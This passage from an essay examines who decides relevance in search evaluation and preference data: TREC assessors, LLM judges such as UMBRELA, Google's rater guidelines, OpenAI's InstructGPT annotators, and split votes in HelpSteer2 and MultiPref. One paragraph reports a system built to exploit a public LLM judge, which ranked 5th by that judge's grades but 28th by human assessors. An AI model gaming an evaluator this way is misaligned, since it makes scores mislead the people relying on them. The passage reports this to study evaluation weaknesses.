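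In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that when scores on a benchmark are close to the maximum, researchers change the evaluation to agree better with what searchers need. They add that a disagreement between two sets of labels cannot show which is wrong, and that both have to be compared with the judgment of the searcher who had the need. The 43 queries here came from anonymous Bing users, who have probably forgotten their questions.

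### Comparing systems and building them

An assessor's personal interpretation of a topic does limited harm when the labels serve only to compare systems, because the same interpretation applies to every system and a different assessor with different habits judges some of the other topics. It can even make sense to preserve that interpretation. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier for each topic on one assessor's labels and used it to judge passages that the assessor had never seen. They write that they "deliberately overfit" to that person. On this collection and two others, the classifiers' labels ranked systems in almost the same order as the human labels did, and 128 judgments per topic were enough to improve on the usual practice of treating unjudged passages as irrelevant.

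This is sound practice for a test, because the standard must stay the same when new systems arrive. The same classifier would make a bad search engine, because if it had learned the dysarthria topic from the assessor who imagined a clinician, it would reject nearly everything the sibling could use.

Developers who train a ranker build one person's reading of a query into the product. The training data usually mark one passage per query as relevant, and developers commonly treat other highly ranked passages as wrong answers, assuming that most of them are. If the person who labelled a query had the clinician in mind, the plain explanation that the sibling needs may become one of those wrong answers. The ranker then learns to rank such passages lower, for this query and similar ones.

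Test labels can influence a ranker too, even if nobody trains on them. Developers see which models score well on the 2019 collection and use those models as teachers, or to pick the wrong answers used as examples in the next round of training. After several rounds, a preference of a few NIST assessors could end up in models whose developers never opened the label file. Parry and colleagues describe this route but do not trace it in any particular system. Craswell and colleagues also warned in 2020 that a ranker that performs well only on labels like those it was trained on is not robust enough for real use, because users may not share the preferences in those labels.

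## Language models as relevance judges

A classifier trained on one assessor's labels, like those of Gienapp and colleagues, carries on that person's standard. Many researchers and search companies now do without the assessor and have a general-purpose language model grade the passages. TREC has tested this with UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, print the whole prompt. It contains the query, one passage, the four grades from TREC's Deep Learning Track, and these steps for the model, which in their study was OpenAI's GPT-4o:

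1. Consider the intent behind the search.
2. Measure how well the passage matches "a likely intent of the query".
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is.
4. Weigh these aspects and give a grade from 0 to 3, without any reasoning.

Two of these steps leave a value choice to the model. A worried relative and a doctor are both likely to search for "warfarin ibuprofen", so the model has to favour one of them or compromise, and the grade doesn't show which it did. Trustworthiness is one of the steps, but the grade definitions omit it, so nobody has specified how much a doubtful source should lower a passage's grade. The standard therefore comes partly from the people who wrote the prompt and partly from how OpenAI trained the model.

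### The TREC 2024 test

TREC's 2024 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track used UMBRELA in a live evaluation. The organisers took 301 new queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, to reduce the risk that GPT-4o had seen labels for them. Nineteen teams entered 77 systems. UMBRELA graded the pooled passages for every query, while NIST's assessors picked queries that interested them and completed 86 usable ones under three arrangements. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the systems by the assessors' labels and by UMBRELA's, using nDCG for the first 20 results:

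| How the assessors worked | Queries | Tau with UMBRELA, scores averaged over queries | Tau with UMBRELA, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, on the full pool | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Alone, after UMBRELA removed passages it had graded 0 | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Correcting UMBRELA's grades, with its zeros removed | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

In the first row, the two sets of labels put about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of systems in opposite orders. Changing human assessors had about as much effect in Voorhees's experiments. But on a typical single query, the two sets ordered about 22 per cent of the pairs differently.

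The assessors and UMBRELA also disagreed about many individual passages. Assessors working alone gave a grade of 0 to an average of 172 passages per query, compared with UMBRELA's 108. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but the assessors gave the second-highest grade to another 384 that UMBRELA had graded highest.

Some of these disagreements were about the standard for relevance. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor rejected. Another passage described the Roman general Marius without naming him. UMBRELA identified him from the clues and gave the passage the top grade, while the assessor gave it a 0. In a third case, the assessor was probably wrong. For a query about why cancer rates were higher "on the east coast", the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people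 of Eastern European heritage.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for comparing systems' average scores, and that combining it with assessors brought no obvious benefit. The second conclusion is less certain because each arrangement covered different queries. The higher single-query agreement in the last row may also be due to anchoring, since those assessors saw the model's grades before choosing their own.

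The study's budget did not cover a second assessor, so it can't show whether UMBRELA differed from NIST's assessors more than another person would have. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) collects figures that allow a rough comparison. In earlier tests, UMBRELA's kappa with human assessors was 0.4 to 0.5 on a two-grade scale, while kappa between two people can exceed 0.5.

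### The case for replacing assessors

The obvious argument for using language models as relevance judges is cost. A typical TREC track needs six contractors for two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The LLM judge UMBRELA covered eleven times as many queries as the assessors who worked without LLM help, and extra queries make a comparison more reliable if the judge's errors are random.

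Another advantage of using language models as judges is consistency. A model doesn't get tired or forget its criteria halfway through a pool, whereas TREC's assessors gave conflicting labels to a good share of near-identical documents.

Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline tests since late 2022. Paul Thomas, Nick Craswell and colleagues described the method in a 2024 paper. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), Bing's researchers chose a prompt whose labels agreed with feedback from real searchers, and found that the model could then do substantially better than hired judges. They also kept checking its labels against those of trained assessors.

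This lets the person with the information need decide what is relevant, as Cleverdon did in Cranfield II, but on a scale he could not have managed. But a prompt whose judgments match those of most searchers could still serve a minority, such as doctors, badly.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had found much weaker results with GPT-3.5, which marked as relevant only half of the documents that TREC-8 assessors had judged relevant. By 2025, TREC was using models from several companies together. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared these models with NIST's assessors on 22 topics, each a two- or three-sentence description of an information need. The systems' average scores under the two sets of judgments again agreed closely, but their scores on single topics agreed less.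 The same two systems came first and second under both sets, but the system that came fourth under the assessors' judgments came eighth under the models'.

The 2025 track also began grading passages by how many subtopics they covered. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models drafted a list of subtopics for each description, and people reviewed and edited it. A passage that dealt with one subtopic got a 2, and one that dealt with four or more got a 4. A passage that gave an excellent answer to one part of the question therefore scored lower than one that gave decent answers to four parts. The assessors and the models both followed this rule, so their agreement isn't evidence that searchers would prefer breadth.

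In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judged the same 812 pairs of queries and legal documents. Three language models graded too generously, with kappa between 0.32 and 0.53 against the human labels. Yet when the researchers used the labels to rank 15 search systems, a model's ranking was in many cases closer than a single auditor's to the ranking from the auditors' combined labels, even though every auditor had contributed to those labels. The models were less reliable when systems were ranked by precision or recall. Still, anyone who relies on one human judge per topic can't reject a model just because it sometimes disagrees with people.

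### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff's objection would hold even for a very good model. He argues that retrieving documents and judging them are the same task, because both are predictions of relevance. Once researchers treat one set of predictions as the answer key, a system that reproduces the key gets a perfect score. A better system must differ from the key somewhere, and it loses marks for each difference. If GPT-4o supplies the key, a successor that corrects GPT-4o's mistakes will score lower than GPT-4o. He also asks why a model that judges relevance so well shouldn't be used as the search engine.

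One reply is that a strong judge can still help to choose between weaker, faster systems when it is too slow and expensive to run in the search engine itself. A company may accept several seconds per passage in a test, but its search engine must answer at once. Soboroff regards the judge's slowness and expense as an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will remove.

Soboroff also accepts that human labels impose a ceiling, since assessors make mistakes and a second person with the same need would judge differently. The ceiling is less absolute than it sounds, though. Suppose a judge labels 80 per cent of passages correctly, system C labels 90 per cent correctly and system D 85 per cent. If the labels are yes or no and the errors are independent, their agreement with the judge is:

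C: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

D: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

The judge correctly ranks C above D, even though both are better than the judge. But a copy of the judge would score 1.00 and rank above both, despite being right only 80 per cent of the time. Shared errors distort the ranking here more than the judge's limited accuracy does.

Soboroff also co-wrote the UMBRELA study, which aimed to settle the question by experiment. High agreement on the systems of 2024 can't settle it, however, because his argument concerns systems that are better than the judge. He does accept some uses of language models. A model that has learned from human labels for the same topics has information that the competing systems lack, so it can judge them. A model could also look for assessors' mistakes.

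### Judges that resemble the systems they judge

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz stressed the problem of shared errors in a 2024 reply to the UMBRELA study. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) quotes their view that there is no fundamental difference between judging relevance with a language model and reranking with one. If developers train a ranker on a model's labels and test it with the same model, the ranker's score will rise even where both are wrong about what the searcher wants.

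They also showed that a team could exploit a judge whose method was public. Balog and colleagues report that a system built for this purpose ranked 5th in the 2024 track by UMBRELA's labels but only 28th by the assessors'. The overall tau is high despite such cases because most of the 77 systems are easy to tell apart. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an experiment in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means that about a quarter of the pairs changed order.

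Balog and colleagues tested the bias directly on the TREC Deep Learning collections from 2019 and 2020. Seven rankers based on language models reordered BM25's top 100 passages. For comparison, the researchers sorted the same passages by NIST's own labels and then spoiled some of these ideal lists by swapping good passages with bad ones. Gemini models from Google acted as judges. These are some of the nDCG scores for 2019:

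| Ranking | NIST's assessors | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal order by NIST's labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal order, best two swapped with worst two | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Weakest language-model ranker | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven rankers above the ideal list in both years. Most of the rankers used models from outside the Gemini family, so a bias toward Gemini output does not fully explain the scores.

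A weakness of the comparison is that the ideal list came from the same labels that gave it 0.892. Any new judge, human or not, would have scored it lower. By NIST's labels, even the ranking by Parry's academics had scored little better than the best systems. Changing the judge can therefore explain why the strongest rankers caught up, but it doesn't explain well why the weakest one overtook. Either the judge and the rankers share errors, or they share correct answers that NIST's assessors missed. The experiment can't distinguish these, but having a second group of people judge the same rankings would help.

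Balog and colleagues found no sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a relevance judge, was biased toward text written by a language model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages, and the judge did not grade the new versions higher. They recommend using models to make better use of human assessors' limited time, but argue that models cannot fully replace the assessors.

### Inflated grades

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on the 2019 and 2020 collections. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45 to 67 per cent of passages higher than NIST's assessors did, and graded 5 to 12 per cent of them lower. They assigned nearly as much probability to their wrong grades as to their right ones, so filtering out uncertain grades would not remove many mistakes.

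The models differed from the assessors in more than leniency, which alone might be a difference in standards. Yu and colleagues also had them pick the better of two passages, and when the order of the passages was reversed, the models contradicted themselves on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. On the pairs where they were consistent, they agreed with the assessors 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Adding the query's words to an irrelevant passage could also raise its grade, which no searcher's needs could justify. Gemma gave most such passages the top grade, though other models were less affected.

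Larger models make fewer of these errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a test of general answer judging, the smallest model reversed 32 per cent of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, while the strongest models reversed 12 to 15 per cent.

Inflation isn't universal either. Saha and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia articles that human assessors had judged for an earlier project, INEX. Llama 3.1 8B accepted over 90 per cent of the relevant articles, but also about 70 per cent of irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 61 to 72 per cent of the relevant articles and rejected nearly 80 per cent of those irrelevant ones. Replacing one model with the other would change the threshold for relevance without anyone deciding to change it.

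### Right answers for the wrong reasons

INEX's assessors had also highlighted the relevant text in each article, so Saha and colleagues could check whether the models picked out the same passages. They gave each model six examples and asked it to extract everything relevant from articles that people had judged relevant. Depending on the examples, GPT-4.1-mini extracted 67 to 84 per cent of the text the assessors had highlighted, and 53 to 62 per cent of what it extracted was highlighted text. With one set of examples, Llama extracted more than half of the article in four out of five cases. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered.

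A model can therefore correctly label a document "relevant" for the wrong reason. It might accept an article on blood thinners for its history of warfarin, while the assessor accepted it for one sentence about ibuprofen. A retrieval-augmented assistant may pass on only part of a document, so if it makes the same mistake, the daughter might not get the ibuprofen warning.

The test shows only that the models often can't find the assessors' reasons. The extracts came from a separate prompt, so they don't show how a model reached its original yes or no. People wouldn't highlight identical text either, and some of the mismatch may come from different ideas of how much context a reader needs.

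### Judges with a personality

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), five models judged passages while imitating ten personalities, one high and one low on each of five traits. Imitating a disagreeable personality most consistently brought the models' judgments closest to the human labels. For example, it raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa on the 2019 collection from 0.246 to 0.283. Disagreeable judges may be stricter, which would offset the models' usual leniency. But no personality was best in every case, and on one collection GPT-4o did best as a highly conscientious judge.

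Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, added roles to UMBRELA's prompt and tested six models. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", one role was a single parent who campaigned for education reform. Another, chosen because it had little to do with the query, was a designer of nightclub interiors. Most of the larger models still ranked systems much as the human assessors did, although the order at the top was less stable. The roles affected Llama 3.1 8B more. On the 2020 collection, its tau with the human ranking fell from 0.902 to 0.627 when the role was an assessor who put evidence first.

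On the 2024 queries, GPT-4o's tau with the assessors' ranking was 0.903 without a role and 0.944 with one set of unrelated roles, such as the nightclub designer. But with those roles, its grades for individual passages agreed less with the assessors' grades. A higher tau is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands searchers better.

These experiments make a neutral judge seem unlikely. When the prompt doesn't specify a role, the model still applies a threshold for relevance and an idea of the searcher that come from its training. Better models should make fewer clear mistakes, such as judging a text relevant because it repeats the query, but greater skill can't determine whether the parent or the teacher should decide what is relevant.

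### How disagreement disappears

Suppose TREC and several search companies all use the same model to judge results for "warfarin ibuprofen". The model grades results as if the searcher were a patient's relative, so it always gives the leaflet a 3 and the study a 1. The organisations' files match perfectly, but doctors still disagree with the leaflet's grade. If two human assessors had judged the results instead, the files might have contained both grades for each document.

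Using one judge throughout also weakens the argument that averaging makes rankings reliable, because a single model has the same biases on every topic. If it rates plain advice slightly higher than clinical studies, averaging over 300 queries will not remove that bias.

Asking the model several times doesn't bring back the missing opinions. *When the Judge Changes* reports that majority votes among copies of a model failed to improve reliability much, because the copies tended to make the same errors. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

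n / (1 + (n - 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine votes provide only as much information as 1.8 independent votes. Models from different companies should be more varied, but perhaps not as varied as people. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a comparison of essay markers, language models nearly always agreed with one another more than they agreed with human markers.

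*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) proposes having a language model write a readable Python program for each topic and using that program to grade the documents. A doctor could open the program for the warfarin query, see that it gave higher grades to simple advice for patients, and object. Somebody would then have to decide whether to rewrite the program or keep a second one for doctors.

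## Rater instructions at Google and OpenAI

A written standard lets outsiders object to a rule rather than to individual labels. Google publishes one for the people who judge its search results. The current edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. About 16,000 contractors, whom Google calls raters, work from the guidelines and must pass a test on them, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a shorter public overview. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google considers the current edition a minor update. It adds examples for features such as AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above some search results.

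### Google's two scales

The first scale, Page Quality, runs from Lowest to Highest and measures how well a page achieves its purpose, regardless of the search query, so a page of jokes can score as high as an encyclopedia article. The rater identifies the page's purpose and gives the lowest grade if the page is harmful or deceptive. Otherwise, the grade depends on the effort and skill behind the content, the reputation of the site and its authors, and their experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness.

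The second scale, Needs Met, measures how helpful a result is to people who typed a particular query:

| Grade | When a rater should use it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Nearly everyone wants one specific thing, and the result provides it |
| Highly Meets | The result is very helpful for any reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | The result is helpful for any reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | The result is less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
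| Fails to Meet | The result is useless to all or almost all searchers |

Google sets a stricter standard for topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", which include health and safety, financial security, and government and civic life. Evacuation routes for a tsunami clearly qualify, a weather forecast might, and the winners of a music award do not. To decide, raters ask whether a careful person would consult an expert to prevent harm or be content with a friend's opinion.

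Pages on these topics must be more accurate and trustworthy to earn a good Page Quality grade. A medical page can earn Highly Meets only if it agrees with established medical opinion, unless the searcher is clearly looking for an alternative view. A patient's account of life on warfarin could still get the highest Page Quality grade, unless it contradicts experts.

This approach resembles Hjørland's, since it makes a profession's view of the evidence part of relevance. Google also counts harm to people who never searched, such as those affected by what a reader does next. Accounts that let the searcher alone decide relevance leave these people out, so including them is a value choice.

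### Working out what the searcher wants

Raters see the query, the searcher's language and country, and sometimes a more exact location, but no narrative. Google tells them to sort a query's possible meanings by how many people probably mean each one. For "mercury", the planet and the chemical element are both common meanings, while a British aircraft from the Second World War is an unlikely one. Raters may look up a query, but Google warns them not to rely on its top results, which may omit a meaning.

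Raters must also set aside their own opinions, religion and politics, and represent "the cultural standards" of their locale. This is harder when a query is about a subject that divides the country than when it is about opening hours.

One of Google's examples is the query "is egg salad healthy". According to the guidelines, the searcher wants health information, such as calories, fat and whether eggs are good for you. If the first result were an accurate page by a hospital dietitian that covered all of this, it would probably get a high Page Quality grade and Highly Meets. It would be very unlikely to get Fully Meets, because no single short answer would satisfy almost everyone.

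Suppose the second result is a carefully tested egg salad recipe without nutritional information. Its Page Quality could be just as high, since Google gives its top grade to a blogger's cookie recipe. But Google doesn't consider a recipe a reasonable thing to want from this query, even if the searcher might want one next, so the result should get Slightly Meets at best. This is a sensible guess about most people, though someone planning lunch might want the recipe.

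For the query "warfarin ibuprofen", the rules accommodate people with less common purposes better than a single assessor might. Relatives and doctors both have reasonable purposes, so the patient leaflet and the study of bleeding rates could both earn Highly Meets. But if they get the same grade, nDCG would give the list the same score whichever came first.

The instructions can still disadvantage smaller groups of searchers. In Google's overview, a page about the Turkish city of Batman fails for a searcher in California who types "batman", because almost nobody there would want it. Someone with family in the city would, however. Google asks raters to give unusual purposes the benefit of the doubt, but they must guess how many people have each purpose.

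### What Google does with the ratings

Google (2023) states that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". The current guidelines state more specifically that no single rating can move a page up or down. Google uses ratings to measure how well its systems work and to improve them by supplying examples of helpful and unhelpful results. These statements are compatible because a rating can help train a ranking system without affecting the page the rater saw. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that court records confirm that ratings supply some of the data Google's ranking systems learn from.

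Rijo also describes October 2023 testimony by Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search. Google combines the ratings for each query, then combines the results across queries into a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Nayak estimated that losing all of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. If the score is a plain average, a 50-point drop on one query in a hundred would have the same effect, so a serious loss for a small group can look like a minor change.

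The ratings thus serve both purposes that a TREC collection and a reward model serve separately. They help Google to choose between versions of its search engine, and they help to build the next version. Raters made 124,942 side-by-side comparisons of results with and without a proposed change in 2023, by Rijo's account. (Those are experiments, each of which may involve many raters.)

When Google first published the full manual in 2015, Google's Mimi Underwood said, "The guidelines reflect what Google thinks search users want." Google's interests are not identical to searchers'. For example, Google makes money from advertising, and under the guidelines, advertisements alone don't justify a low grade. Raters must also turn off their ad blockers. This rule has an innocent explanation, since most people see the advertisements and a rater who didn't would misjudge the page, but it means that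 raters don't represent searchers who use ad blockers.

*Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has added to its advice for website owners an explanation of how raters review a page's main content. Owners who follow the advice will produce more of what raters reward, so the raters' standard may influence what people write as well as what they find.

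### How OpenAI chose its annotators

In 2022 OpenAI used human preferences to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method. Annotators wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the annotators were mostly judging answers to other people's requests.

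OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, which supply freelance labour, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that OpenAI's researchers screened applicants by labelling a small amount of data themselves and measuring how often each applicant agreed with them. Part of the screening test concerned sensitive content.

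Measuring how often applicants agree with the researchers can test how careful they are. An applicant who overlooks an obvious threat in an answer has made an error, and OpenAI had good reason to hire someone else. But the same test can screen out people who read the answer carefully and disagree about what is offensive, because a low score doesn't show whether an applicant was careless or had a different view.

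A screening test can also create agreement. Suppose that 60 out of 100 applicants prefer plain answers and 40 prefer technical ones. Two applicants picked at random will share a preference about 52 per cent of the time. If the researchers prefer plain answers and their test removes 30 of the 40 applicants who don't, two of the remaining 70 will agree about 76 per cent of the time, although nobody has become more careful or changed their mind.

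InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Screening probably does not explain most of this agreement, because a second group from the same suppliers, who did not take the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. This is similar to or slightly better than the agreement between Parry's academics when they judged relevance.

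OpenAI wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for help with something dangerous, a full answer could therefore be preferred during training but not in the evaluation. Anyone who later combined the two sets of labels would see annotators contradicting themselves, even if they had followed their instructions perfectly both times.

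The annotators' preferences had a large effect. The annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This matters because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in earlier work with Scale AI, had pointed out a problem with having the same people supply the training labels and judge the result. A good score then shows that the model has learned to please them, but not that their ratings capture what matters. A second group from the same suppliers only partly solves the problem, since it may share the first group's habits.

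Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They also called for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

### When the principles conflict or fall silent

Putting one principle first settles some conflicts, but annotators still have to decide what counts as helpful or harmful. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and compares it with judges' discretion. Anthropic, for example, largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful and harmful in an early dataset.

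Buyl and colleagues take a list of principles, ask which of two answers each principle favours, and sort the pairs of answers into three cases:

| Case | Definition | Example for the warfarin question |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other | One answer gives the clinic's number and the other is otherwise identical |
| Conflict | Two principles favour different answers | One answer is more reassuring and the other refers the daughter to a doctor |
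| Indifference | No principle favours either answer | The answers differ only in word order |

When the principles favor different answers, the annotator's choice shows which principle she put first. When no principle favors either answer, the list of principles can't explain her choice. When the principles favor the same answer and she picks the other, Buyl and colleagues call her choice arbitrary.

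To compare priorities, they count how often an annotator sides with each principle when it conflicts with another. They then weight each principle with the formula that the Bradley-Terry model applies to answers, rank the principles by weight, and measure the share of pairs that two judges put in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50 per cent of pairs on average.

They applied this to two public datasets about safety, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from an earlier project, and GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. The table gives results for the human annotators and some of the models:

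| Judge | Choices against a consensus (Anthropic / PKU) | Difference from human priorities (Anthropic / PKU) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% / 14.4% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% / 13.6% | 14.3% / 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before training with that reward model | 66.1% / 48.2% | 69.0% / 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B afterwards | 67.3% / 50.3% | 71.2% / 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% / 7.7% | 52.8% / 16.1% |
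| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 6.9% | 36.6% / 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% / 0.9% | 35.1% / 25.1% |

The 28.9 per cent is not an error rate, because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and "consensus" here means GPT-4o's reading of them. One principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favour neither response, so an annotator could go against it for a good reason that isn't on the list. The annotator could also have been careless, or GPT-4o could have misapplied the principle. GPT-4o's own tiny figure doesn't show good judgment since, as Buyl and colleagues point out, it was mostly agreeing with itself.

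The reward model came close to the annotators' priorities, but training Llama-3 with it did not move Llama-3 towards them. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may not pass on people's discretion. Their test is not ideal for showing this, because they asked Llama-3 to choose between two answers instead of examining the answers it wrote. On the Anthropic data, it chose against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. Llama-3 may just have been poor at comparing answers, and a model can get better at writing answers without getting better at comparing them.

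The annotators' instructions also made a large difference. PKU's annotators gave a general preference and also said which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The priorities behind their general preferences differed by 25.6 per cent from those behind their helpfulness choices and by 32.1 per cent from those behind their safety choices. Changing the question therefore changed the apparent priorities at least as much as replacing the people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o did. Instructions had the same influence in the Anthropic data, where annotators gave low priority to being helpful, which is unsurprising in a set of comparisons about avoiding harm.

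Longer lists of principles would not remove the need for discretion. A new principle may settle some cases that the existing ones don't, but it will probably conflict with them in other cases. Replacing people with a model doesn't remove discretion either. In Anthropic's account of an earlier constitution for its model Claude, the model drew one principle from the list each time it compared two answers. The list didn't specify which principle should take priority in a conflict, so the result could depend on which one was drawn.

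Buyl and colleagues compare current practice to a kangaroo court. The comparison goes further than their evidence, because an annotator may have had a good reason that the form gave her no room to write down. But they are right that a judge must give reasons and can be overruled on appeal, while a preference label includes neither the reason nor any objection. In the TREC Legal Track, teams could appeal because the appointed lawyer had explained the standard. Buyl and colleagues recommend that datasets record annotators' reasons, and that developers report how much discretion annotators had and how they used it.

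### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2022 paper disclosed a good deal about its annotation process, including the number of annotators, the screening, the conflicting priorities and the rates of agreement. A 2025 review by Chalkidis, cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

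Google, by contrast, became more open about its rater instructions, though not entirely by choice. Rijo notes that its manual leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012 before Google published a 43-page version in 2013 and the full text in 2015. Readers can therefore dispute its rules, such as the one about egg salad recipes. Google also reports that about 7,000 of its raters work in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. But the manual doesn't explain how Google combines ratings when raters disagree, so nobody outside the company can check what happens to a minority's view.

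Instructions alone would not be enough for preference data, because two groups can follow the same instructions and choose different answers. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should treat annotation like an opinion survey by deciding which population the annotators should represent, recruiting to match it, and recording enough about each person to correct the balance later. Hiring people partly because they agree with the researchers fits poorly with this approach.

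The correction is simple. Suppose a fifth of an assistant's users are over 65, but only 2 of its 40 annotators are. They make up 5 per cent of the annotators, so each of their labels should count four times as much as it would in a representative sample. But two people would then represent a fifth of all users, and if one of them were careless or unusual, the weighting would magnify the error. Recruiting six more older annotators would be safer, but a developer that never recorded anyone's age would not know that it needed them.

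## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: what a reward model does with a split vote

Developers often collect several votes on an answer and publish only the result. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built a widely used public dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 American annotators scored answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. At least three people scored each answer, and two more did so if the first scores were more than 2 points apart. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. Their supplier, Scale AI, removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. The researchers then dropped about 10 per cent of the samples because the scores were still more than 2 points apart. In total, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations.

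During this process, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Better instructions may explain some of the rise, since the team clarified difficult cases such as how to judge an answer to an unclear request. But keeping only the three closest scores would have raised kappa anyway. If five people gave a plain answer to the warfarin question scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the published file would include only the 4s and show perfect agreement.

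Wang and colleagues knew that some of the differences came from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. On RewardBench, the usual test, a reward model trained on the data scored 92.0 per cent, the best result at the time. But RewardBench marks one answer in each pair as correct, so it can't test whether a reward model can detect a split vote. Other developers still filter this way. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports dropping 15 per cent of samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on the better output.

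### How often annotators split

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the creators of HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, to release the individual votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. Two of the four were experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as having a graduate degree in a relevant subject. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those missing from the original release, with three to five annotators each.

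MultiPref's annotators said which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators had only scored the answers, so the researchers subtracted one score from the other and counted a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. Annotators diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

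Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is far below Nvidia's 0.791, partly because it includes the discarded votes and partly because it measures agreement on preferences between two answers instead of scores for one.

These figures alone don't show that people want different things, because fairly ordinary carelessness could produce splits about as often as Zhang and colleagues found them. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Four annotators would all pick the same answer with probability 0.9^4 + 0.1^4, or 66 per cent, so they would split on 34 per cent of pairs. Three annotators would split on 27 per cent. The comparison is rough, because real annotators could also call a tie. The case for real differences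 in preference depends on what the annotators disagreed about.

### Ten causes of disagreement

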